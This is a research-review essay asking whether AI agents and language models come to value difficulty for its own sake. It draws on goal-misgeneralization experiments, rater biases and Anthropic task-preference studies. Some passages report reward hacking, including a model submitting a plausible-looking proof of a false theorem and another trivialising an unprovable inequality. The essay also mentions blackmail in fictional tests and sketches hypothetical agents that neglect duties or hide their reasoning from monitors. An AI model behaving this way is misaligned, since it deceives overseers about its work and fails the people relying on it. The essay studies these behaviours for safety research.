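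Raters' preference for longer answers is partly justified, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. When researchers used two methods to weaken the link between length and reward, their reward models became worse at predicting people's choices overall. The models also failed more than twice as often on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

The preference for longer answers may be small in some collections of ratings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, and that length alone could not separate the two. A reward model examined in *PIKA* (2025) showed a similarly mild preference. Given five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, it chose answers that were 7.5 percent longer on average than the ones it rejected. It picked the longest answer 30.8 percent of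 the time, versus 20 percent expected by chance.

Some newer reward models even favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, measuring how often each preferred a right answer to a wrong one. An older model did so 84 percent of the time when the right answer was wordy, but only 50 percent when it was concise. The four newer models all did better when the right answer was concise. One of them preferred the right answer 81 percent of the time when it was concise and 56 percent when it was wordy.

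Engineers increasingly use language models as raters, and these also differ from one another. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared four judges on padded answers, using a score that is positive if the judge favours the padding. Three scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while a Claude model scored −0.12. All four usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short, so they could recognize when extra length was useful.

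Two answers to the same prompt can differ in length, so a preference for length can affect which one raters choose. But a model can add words to an easy answer as readily as to a hard one. If raters favour length, the easiest way to please them is to write more in response to any question, and the model gains nothing by seeking out harder ones.

### Familiar answers

Raters also seem to favour text that is easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to older findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They write a rater's score for an answer as:

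score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The probability comes from a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained on ratings. A positive α means that raters favour typical answers, whereas α would be negative if they valued rare answers for being rare.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. They then checked whether people had rated the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less predictable than the other answer to one standard deviation more predictable.

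The researchers also looked at four collections of preferences, two of them from human raters. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 52 and 62 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence because they did not match these answers for correctness, so the more predictable answer may simply have been better.

Training can magnify a modest bias. Engineers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from the base model, with a strength β. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that when several answers are equally good, training raises each one's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If α equals β, the power is 2, and an answer that the base model gives 80 percent of the time, with an equally good alternative making up the other 20 percent, rises to 94 percent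 after training. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so a premium for hard prompts would have no effect here either.

Other forces can outweigh this one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models' answers vary more than the human answers they should match.

Typicality bias works against rare answers, whereas a difficulty premium would favour unlikely successes. The same rater could still have both, because an answer can be hard to find and easy to read. For example, a correct olympiad solution written in plain textbook style might please both a rater who likes familiar prose and one who admires difficulty.

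## How difficulty could become part of an agent's goal

Engineers and raters can make difficulty part of the reward, on purpose or by accident. An agent could also learn to pursue difficulty when it isn't part of the reward. If high-payoff outcomes in training were usually hard to achieve, the agent might learn to pursue difficulty as well as payoff, which would be a case of goal misgeneralization.

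### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. By the paper's definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. If the agent gets stuck or wanders at random, its skills have failed to carry over, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

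Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

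It did pick up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment with the game in which a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading right or for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. But the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, was highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it in 950 test images. The policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals, so a difficulty premium in an agent's value estimates may not appear in its choices.

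A little variety in training largely prevented the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. Some stand-ins take more variety to prevent. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, which was placed somewhere in a region at the top right. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

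### Which goal an agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt stand-ins that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they involve simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often. In one of their experiments, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

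That agent may have done needless work because it had learned to value keys, which is a simpler explanation than a preference for difficulty. Nothing suggests that it would have valued the keys less if they had been easier to reach.

When two features are equally good guides to reward, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes.

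Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one goal object, and others had two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Among the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

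Values learned in the first stage of training often survived the second. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less than it otherwise would have. This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats. However, a mathematical model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it, so training order explains only a small part of the variation in those choices. The experiments also used only one kind of network and one training run per agent.

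### Difficulty as a stand-in for payoff

None of these agents could have learned to pursue difficulty itself, because the researchers never varied it separately. The calculation below applies a simplified version of Brown and Young's model to difficulty and is not one of their results.

Suppose an agent estimates what an outcome is worth as

a × payoff + b × difficulty

where a and b are weights that training adjusts. In training, every outcome is either hard and worthwhile, with both features equal to 1, or easy and worthless, with both equal to 0. Any two weights that add up to one then give perfect estimates. If the agent starts with both weights at zero and corrects its errors a little at a time, every correction raises the two weights equally, so both end up at one half. This is also the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares.

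| Outcome | In training? | True worth | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and worthwhile | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Easy and worthless | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Easy and worthwhile | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard and worthless | No | 0 | 0.5 |

After flawless training, the agent values an easy, worthwhile outcome no more than a hard, worthless one.

The weights are equal only if the agent learns about both features at the same rate. In Brown and Young's model, the agent learns faster about more salient features, and each feature's share of the value is proportional to its learning rate. If the agent learned about difficulty four times as fast as payoff, the weights would be 0.8 for difficulty and 0.2 for payoff, and it would prefer the hard, worthless outcome. This could happen if difficulty were easier to see than payoff. For example, an olympiad problem usually looks hard, but a problem whose solution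 would matter may look like any other.

The result also depends on earlier training. If the agent already gave difficulty a weight of 0.6, perhaps because it had learned from human writing that admires hard-won success, training would add 0.2 to each weight and leave difficulty at 0.8. If it had first learned to give payoff its full weight of 1, its estimates would already be right, so training would not increase the weight on difficulty.

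Varied training removes the error. To value easy, worthwhile outcomes correctly as well, the agent needs a weight on worth, a, of 1, and therefore a weight on difficulty, b, of 0. But the correction is slow if such outcomes are rare. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is easy and worthwhile and the rest are hard and worthwhile. The agent then learns to separate the two features about 400 times more slowly than it learned that the weights sum to 1, or about 40 times more slowly if one outcome in ten is easy and worthwhile. Training that stops once the agent scores well could easily stop before the error is gone.

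An agent could plausibly learn to value difficulty as a stand-in for reward only if harder successes earned more in training and the agent learned what a success is worth separately from its chance of succeeding. If every right answer earned one point, an agent that learned how much reward to expect from attempting each question would give difficulty a negative weight, because it would succeed less often on harder questions. Even if both conditions are met, observers cannot tell from high reward whether the agent has learned to pursue difficulty or reward. Turner made this point about any feature that always accompanies reward.

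### How large the premium has to be

A small difficulty premium would be harmless. With a payoff of u, a chance of success p and a premium of size k that the agent gets only when it succeeds, the average value of an attempt is

p(u + k(1 − p)) = (u + k)p − kp²

Its slope is u + k − 2kp, so it peaks at p = (u + k)/(2k). This is below 1 only if k is greater than u. With a smaller premium, the agent always prefers a better chance of success when payoffs are equal, and it never gains by making its own task harder. With u = 1, the formula gives these values:

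| Premium (k) | Attempt with p = 0.9 | Attempt with p = 0.6 | Chance of success the agent likes best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.71 | 2.76 | 0.56 |

An agent with k = 1 still chooses the easier goal, while one with k = 3 chooses the harder one. In general, the agent switches from a goal with success probability p₁ to a harder one with probability p₂ when k exceeds u/(p₁ + p₂ − 1). For the two goals in the table, the threshold is k = 2. The probabilities for the tray and the jar add up to 1, which is why no premium of this kind could make the arm choose the jar.

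The agent in the two-feature model is at the threshold. It gives payoff and difficulty a weight of one half each, so u and k are both 0.5 for a worthwhile goal. Although it misjudges what outcomes are worth, it would still take the easier route to a worthwhile one. If difficulty were slightly more salient than payoff, the agent would begin to prefer some risk of failure.

An agent that valued hard attempts whether or not they succeeded would have the same threshold, but above it the agent would do best by making success impossible.

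### What an agent above the threshold would do

Nobody has reported a trained agent with a premium this large. The risks below are derived from the formula, with u = 1 and k = 3 unless stated otherwise. Each is compared with the closest behaviour researchers have observed.

**Escalation.** This agent prefers tasks with a two-thirds chance of success, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose practice doubles its odds on every task. Its old tasks now have odds of 4 to 1, so it moves on to tasks that used to be coin flips and now have odds of 2 to 1. If it had stayed with its original task through ten doublings, it would fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Because it keeps moving to harder tasks, it still fails one time in three, for the same payoff. Researchers have observed tasks getting harder in this way in self-play, where the proposer's reward depended on the solver's failures. They have not reported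 it in an agent that chose its own tasks and gained no reward from their difficulty.

**Self-made obstacles.** If the agent is certain to succeed, an attempt is worth 1 to it, but it can raise that to 1.33 by lowering its chance of success to two thirds. It might do this by refusing a useful tool, skipping a check or leaving the work until the last minute, and the person relying on it would lose a third of the results. Whether the agent has this incentive depends on how it measures difficulty. If it counts only the difficulty that remains after doing its best, it gains nothing by handicapping itself. If it has learned to value visible signs of difficulty, it may just make its work look complicated, which need not lower its chance of success. The closest observed case is the convoluted theorems that Bailey and colleagues found in self-play, but the proposer wrote them for a different model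 to prove and got more reward when that model struggled.

An agent that values difficulty may neglect easy duties. Suppose it has a routine duty worth 1 point, such as checking a backup, and succeeds 99 percent of the time. Including the premium for difficulty, the agent values attempting the duty at 1.02 points. It places a slightly higher value on attempting a harder project worth only half a point, with a 58 percent chance of success. If the agent has time for only one, it chooses the project and earns an average of 0.29 points instead of 0.99. It would abandon the duty for a completely worthless project only if k were above about 4.1. I know of no experiment in which an agent neglected an easy task because the task was easy.

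Suppose an agent that values difficulty can reach a goal by a safe route that works 95 percent of the time or a risky one that works 70 percent of the time. If failure carries no penalty beyond the missed payoff, the safe route is worth 1.09 to the agent and the risky one 1.33. It would keep choosing the risky route until the penalty for each failure reached 0.95 points, almost as much as a success is worth. An ordinary agent would choose the safe route even with no penalty. The danger is greatest when failures hurt somebody else and the agent places no value on avoiding those failures. The closest observed case is the game-playing agents that kept jumping over a moving skull, but they were getting a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

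An agent may also choose hard goals because it overestimates its chances. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and misjudge whether they can reach them. It calls these errors "feasibility delusions" and explains that an agent with fewer of them is less likely to favour a bad target. An experimenter could distinguish overconfidence from a premium on difficulty by giving the agent accurate estimates of its chances. An agent that was only overconfident should switch to the easier goal, whereas one with a large enough premium would not.

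### Why it may not happen

An agent may learn to pursue something simpler that usually accompanies difficulty, instead of difficulty itself. A goal like "move right" requires no knowledge of the agent's own abilities, but difficulty depends on how often this particular agent succeeds, which it can learn only from many attempts. The agent might therefore learn to pursue long problems, or problems with the word "olympiad" in the title, and would then be easy to mislead about how difficult a problem is.

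This objection is weaker for agents whose value function already tracks their chances of success, and for language models, which already have the concept of difficulty from human writing. Such agents may not have to work out what difficulty is from scratch, though training won't necessarily lead them to value it.

Ordinary training also discourages an agent from making tasks needlessly hard. An agent that lowered its chance of success from 1 to two thirds would lose a third of its average reward, and training would push it back toward the easy method. In the two-feature model, the agent learns that easy outcomes can be worthwhile from every task it can choose to finish easily.

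That protection applies only to choices that the agent makes in training. A language model can complicate its own solution to a problem, so training can discourage complications that make it fail. Training discourages other complications only if the reward takes length or time into account. Engineers usually choose the problems, so the model gets little practice at choosing between easy and hard tasks. Self-made obstacles are therefore less likely to survive training than escalation or neglect of easy duties, which an agent can show only once it has some freedom over what to work on. Similarly, the agent with the keys delayed its reward by collecting useless ones, but it had never encountered a useless key in training.

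Even if training made a model like hard problems in one setting, it might not like them in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional tests that gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included thoughtful reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 percent. But training on situations so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

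A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, had wider effects. Training on 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) improved the test result as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the near-copies, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

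These experiments concern ethics rather than difficulty, and most trained the model to imitate examples instead of rewarding it for success. If the same pattern holds for difficulty, training a model on essays about why struggle makes success worthwhile would be more likely to give it a general liking for hard tasks than rewarding it for solving hard mathematics problems. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by training one copy of a model each way and then letting both choose among unrelated tasks of varying difficulty.

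If a liking for difficulty does spread, it may also be hard to notice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere are increasingly concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. A model might therefore choose a task because it is hard but give an ordinary reason for the choice. The Anthropic team studies models' internal workings partly to anticipate how training will shape their behaviour.

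### Training on the cases an agent gets wrong

If rare cases can correct a wrong goal, engineers could look for them and train the agent on them more often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a way to automate this. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible average score in that level minus the agent's average score. In minimax regret training, a program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels to reduce its maximum regret across levels.

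Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail when few levels distinguish the intended goal from a stand-in. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and only 1 percent of levels distinguish the two. An agent that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score may leave the wrong goal in place. By contrast, if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the agent will score within 0.01 of the best on any mixture of levels the search could have chosen.

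They tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" could stand in for "go to the cheese". With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of levels. All the regret-based methods worked when it was elsewhere in 1 percent, and some worked at even lower percentages. In a second maze, where the stand-in was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training also worked at 1 percent.

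The third maze was a version of the game with keys and chests, and here one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The program had no access to the best possible score in each level, so it used the highest score that any attempt had achieved. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so the program underestimated the agent's regret in exactly the levels that were most useful for training. When the researchers supplied the true best scores, the most flexible method worked in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. If training contained no informative levels, the methods helped only when the program could create some by editing other levels.

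Training on high-regret cases is different from training on difficult ones. Suppose an arm succeeds one time in ten at the jar. The jar is hard, but if no arm could do better, the arm's regret there is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training an agent to raise its worst score, instead of to reduce its worst regret, can still produce the wrong goal when no agent could score well in some situations. The agent may train mostly on those situations and learn little from the rest.

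The most useful training cases for an agent that had learned to value difficulty would often be easy ones. The agent that dropped its routine duty for a harder project collected 0.29 points instead of 0.99, so its regret was 0.70. A program that searches for high-regret cases would keep offering it that choice until it learned to do the duty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this use of the method, since their stand-ins were places and objects.

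The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual cases. If the reward came from raters who gave an extra point for the harder feat, dropping the duty could earn a high score and leave little or no regret to correct.

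## What trained language models choose

Researchers have offered language models many thousands of choices between easier and harder tasks. Some recent models tend to take the harder one, but this could mean that they value either difficulty itself or something else that hard tasks usually have.

### Anthropic's tournament of tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on how the model behaved in tests, describes an experiment on which tasks models prefer. It used 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 were based on things people really ask for, such as help with coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 included harmful requests and tasks that let the model pick its own topic. Over 50 rounds, the researchers showed each model pairs of tasks and asked it to complete the one it preferred. They converted the results into Elo ratings,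 which are also used to rank chess players. A task rated 200 points above another should be chosen over it about 76 percent of the time.

A language model also rated every task on seven dimensions. On the difficulty scale, a lookup with a one-word answer scored 0 and research-level work scored 10. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted which tasks a model chose. The link with difficulty appeared to strengthen as models became more capable, and it was strongest in Mythos Preview.

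A year earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 described the opposite trend, a weak preference for easier tasks. The comparison is rough because that test used different tasks and sorted them only into easy, medium and hard. Some change would also be unsurprising, since tasks that Opus 4 often failed may be routine for Mythos Preview, and a plain reward maximizer would then have less reason to avoid them. Greater ability can explain why a preference for easy tasks disappears, but not why a preference for hard ones replaces it.

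Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Inventing languages was among the tasks Mythos Preview most preferred, so the researchers tested variations on it. The model's preference was just as strong for designing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystem, but much weaker for writing a simple vocabulary list. A vocabulary list is easier to produce than a language, but it is also simpler and less original, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

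The tasks that Mythos Preview preferred were often not the ones it considered most helpful. Most changes to the wording of the question made little difference to the rankings, which had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But when the researchers asked which task in each pair was more helpful, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the model's preferences. In one example, the model chose to develop an art experience about the senses of a non-human animal instead of a cheap water filter. It acknowledged that the filter was more useful but found the art captivating.

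So the model's choices do not simply follow its own estimates of usefulness. Difficulty could explain some of the gap, but the example is not evidence of this, since designing a working water filter may well be harder than describing an art installation.

The researchers also measured, in four models, patterns of activity that correspond to emotion words. Preferred tasks tended to activate patterns for intense emotions, both pleasant ("ecstatic") and unpleasant ("alarmed"). This is a little like Brehm's theory that a goal looks more attractive when a person has mobilized energy for it. But a request can be intense without being hard. For example, one of Mythos Preview's highest-rated tasks was to help a worried owner understand an old dog's blood tests.

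### Changing only the difficulty

In the tournament, hard and easy tasks differed in many other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes a more careful test. The researchers generated families of tasks, varying only one dimension within each family. They compared every version with the same reference tasks and calculated a slope, the average change in how often a version won for each step up in difficulty.

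Mythos 5 had the steepest slope of any model tested, slightly above Mythos Preview's. But for every model, preference rose with difficulty and then fell for the hardest tasks. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes only a slight preference for harder tasks.

| Model | Date of report | Preference about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Weakly prefers easier tasks |
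| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Prefers harder tasks, more than any earlier model tested |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Prefers harder tasks slightly more than Mythos Preview, except for the hardest |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Slightly prefers harder tasks, but dislikes the hardest more than Mythos 5 does |

The preference persisted but did not keep growing. Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but its preference for difficulty is less clear. All these models come from one company, which also changed its training between them, so the earlier rise may have had little to do with capability.

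These models more consistently preferred what Anthropic calls generativity, which means inventing something new instead of retrieving what is already known. In Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, this preference kept rising to the top of the generativity scale, without the drop seen for difficulty.

A difficulty premium could produce the rise and fall. As shown earlier, an agent with a large enough premium on success likes moderately hard goals best. An agent with no such premium could show the same pattern if harder tasks were more interesting. Suppose a model values each success at 1 point plus a bonus for interest, whatever the odds:

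- A trivial version of a task always succeeds and has no bonus, so an attempt is worth 1.
- A harder version succeeds 90 percent of the time and has a bonus of 0.5, so an attempt is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.
- The hardest version succeeds 30 percent of the time and has a bonus of 0.8, so an attempt is worth 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54.

The model prefers the middle version because it is interesting and usually succeeds. Making that version less likely to succeed without making it more interesting would only lower its value.

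### Difficulty or interest?

Anthropic's task families come closer to the fixed-payoff test than anything else here, but they do not meet it. The researchers set the difficulty without measuring how often each model would succeed. They also did not check whether the models saw the harder versions as equally worthwhile, and a user who asks for a harder proof may seem to need more help.

The distinction between judged difficulty and the chance of success matters a lot for Mythos Preview's favourite tasks. Inventing a language for an imaginary civilization, for example, is elaborate work that a judge may reasonably call difficult. But the task is easy by the definition used here, because there is no answer key and a capable model will nearly always produce something acceptable.

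In the tournament, Anthropic found that judged difficulty also correlated strongly with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83). If a model cared only about complexity, and its ratings of tasks correlated with complexity at 0.50, those ratings would still correlate with difficulty at about 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.42, assuming nothing else linked the ratings to difficulty. An analyst who looked only at that number might wrongly conclude that the model liked hard tasks.

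An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that boredom is part of the explanation. They offered 20 models two versions of the same task, one always twice as long as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious (sorting words alphabetically, converting temperatures and writing numbers as Roman numerals), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

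A model that only favored shorter outputs would choose the shorter version of tedious and creative chores equally often. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds at the same output length and measured how much more often each model chose the shorter version when the chore was tedious. This gap, called tedium aversion, tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, a result that chance would produce about one time in ten. The more capable reasoning models chose shorter tedious chores and longer creative ones.

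The more capable reasoning models tended to choose extra work where they could hardly fail and to avoid it where mistakes could build up. This is roughly the opposite of what a strong preference for improbable success would produce. Extra length adds little risk of failure for crossword clues, which have no single right answer, but it adds more for sorting. A model that puts each word in the right place 99.9 percent of the time would sort 80 words without a mistake 92 percent of the time and 160 words 85 percent of the time. If both lists had the same payoff, a premium on improbable success of more than about 1.3 times that payoff would lead the model to choose the longer list. A strong enough dislike of repetition could still hide a preference for difficulty.

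Wang and colleagues also let the models write on any topic. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays "contemplative". The researchers then wrote questions to prompt this kind of writing and mixed them with questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the researchers' questions, followed by questions that asked it to explain a concept. Neither kind is necessarily hard for a language model, so models can strongly prefer a task for reasons other than difficulty.

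An aversion to tedium could explain much of the pattern in Anthropic's tournament if the easy tasks were also the dull ones. It does not explain all of it, because a lookup with a one-word answer is trivial but too quick to be tedious. A broader preference for interesting work would explain both cases, but its origin is unclear. Wang and colleagues could not tell when the preference arose because they had no access to models from before this later training. They point out that developers have every reason to want models that do tedious work willingly.

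### Preferences change with the persona

A language model's choices also depend on the character it is playing. Most chatbots play a helpful assistant by default, but a short prompt can give them another persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the preferences of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using a pool of 6,000 tasks. When Gemma played an evil persona, its preferences correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant, meaning that it tended slightly to dislike the tasks the assistant liked.

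Even telling a model that it adored cheese made it prefer tasks about cheese. A company that put "you love a challenge" in its instructions might therefore give a model a preference for difficulty that didn't come from training, and a different instruction might remove a preference the model had learned in training.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict from a model's internal activity how much the default assistant liked each task. The same probe partly predicted what the evil persona liked, with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' tastes were slightly opposed. When the researchers strengthened the pattern of activity the probe detects for one task in a pair and weakened it for the other, they could move Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.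 The personas seem to share part of the mechanism for liking a task, even though they like different tasks.

If Mythos 5 prefers hard tasks only as the helpful assistant, the preference may belong to a character that Anthropic trained it to play, which makes it harder to say that the model itself values difficulty. The preference would still matter in practice, since users mostly deal with that character, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model would do after its behaviour drifted. In three simulated therapy sessions that Anthropic picked out because Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character, the model also rated its own situation more negatively than usual. Such drift was rare in Anthropic's tests, and the researchers did not check whether it changed which tasks the model preferred.

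Gilg and colleagues did not use their probe to study difficulty, but an experimenter could compare its readings for easy and hard tasks with the same payoff, under several personas. If the readings showed a preference for the harder task under every persona, that preference would be less likely to come from the assistant's character alone.

### What cheating can and cannot show

Models sometimes take shortcuts, which we might not expect if they valued success more because it was hard to achieve. While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found examples of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. The model also once worked out that a theorem it had to prove was false, yet handed in a plausible-looking proof without saying so.

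Such cheating is some evidence against a large difficulty premium, but the evidence is weaker the harder the honest route was. Suppose success is worth 1 point, cheating always works, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. With a premium of size k on honest success, the honest attempt is worth p(1 + k(1 − p)), and the model prefers it to cheating only if k is greater than 1/p. The premium therefore has to be more than 1.5 times the payoff if the honest chance is two thirds, and more than ten times the payoff if it is one in ten. The false theorem had no honest proof, so no premium would have been large enough. A model that cheats on a nearly hopeless task could still have quite a large premium.

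A model might also prefer to work on hard problems but have no preference about how it solves them. It would pick an olympiad problem over a times-table question, then copy the answer if it found one. People do something similar when they choose a difficult crossword and look up the last few answers.

Some cheating seems to follow repeated failure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model noticed this but first attempted a genuine proof. As it kept failing, an internal pattern associated with the word "desperate" became more active, and the model eventually made the problem trivial by setting the free variables to zero. The researchers saw the same pattern rise before some other cases of reward hacking. A model might therefore cheat because it cannot find an honest solution, regardless of its initial estimate of the difficulty.

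A low rate of cheating would be even weaker evidence of a preference for difficulty, because a model trained to be honest or to follow instructions may also rarely cheat. A more informative test would offer the model a shortcut it is allowed to use. A model that valued difficulty enough would decline the shortcut, even though taking it would not be dishonest.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

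To isolate difficulty, an experimenter needs to change a model's chance of success without making the task longer, more complex or more interesting. One way is to change only the pass mark. For example, a model could choose between two sets of 10 puzzles of the same kind, one requiring 6 correct answers to pass and the other 8. If it had an 80 percent chance of solving each puzzle, it would have a 97 percent chance of passing the first set and a 68 percent chance of passing the second.

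The experimenter should measure these rates directly, because a model that misunderstands one puzzle may misunderstand them all. With 1,000 attempts at each kind of set, the estimates would usually be within three percentage points of the truth. The experimenter should also tell the model its measured chances, so that it does not choose the higher pass mark out of overconfidence, and start a new conversation for each choice, so that the model has no reason to practise for later rounds.

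Passing either set could earn one point. A model would then choose the higher pass mark only if its premium were more than about 1.5 times the payoff. To detect smaller premiums, the experimenter could keep the payoff for the harder set at one point and vary the payoff for the easier one. The formula for a premium on success predicts the payoff at which the model would switch from one to the other:

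| Premium (k) | Payoff for the easier set at which the model is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.28 |

With no premium, the model should choose the easier set whenever that set offers more than 0.70 points. If the model keeps choosing the harder set until the easier one offers 0.89, it has a premium about as large as the payoff. A single choice with equal payoffs would not have been enough to detect this premium.

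The model's choices between puzzles might reflect only its attitude to risk, so it should also choose between two lotteries with the same chances of success as the puzzles, 97 and 68 percent. A general preference for long odds would raise the switching point for both the lotteries and the puzzles. If the switching point rose only for the puzzles, the model would be placing extra value on doing something it could have failed to do.

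The model's choice might also reflect an assumption that a higher pass mark means better work, or that the experimenter would admire it for choosing one. The instructions should therefore explain that nobody will use the answers and that the pass mark affects only the point. Anthropic's question about helpfulness would be a useful check. If the model answered that attempting the harder set was more helpful, the payoffs would not be equal by its own judgment. The experimenter should also randomize the order of the options, because in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1.

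Repeating the test with dull and interesting puzzles would help to explain Anthropic's results. Multiplying long numbers without a calculator is dull, and the experimenter can adjust how often the model succeeds. If a model preferred interesting puzzles to dull ones but switched at 0.70 within each kind, its apparent preference for difficult puzzles would really be a preference for interesting ones. If it switched at a higher payoff even for long multiplication, boredom could not explain the result. The experimenter should run both versions with the default assistant and with several other personas.

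This would show whether a model has a difficulty premium, but not where the premium came from. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) demonstrate a method in *Social Priors* that could help find its source. They trained copies of the same model on sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations, changing only why people in them used AI. Copies trained on documents about users exploiting others sent less money to people in trust games than copies trained on ones about users helping others. The documents changed the models' beliefs even when those about exploitation made up only 1 percent of the training text.

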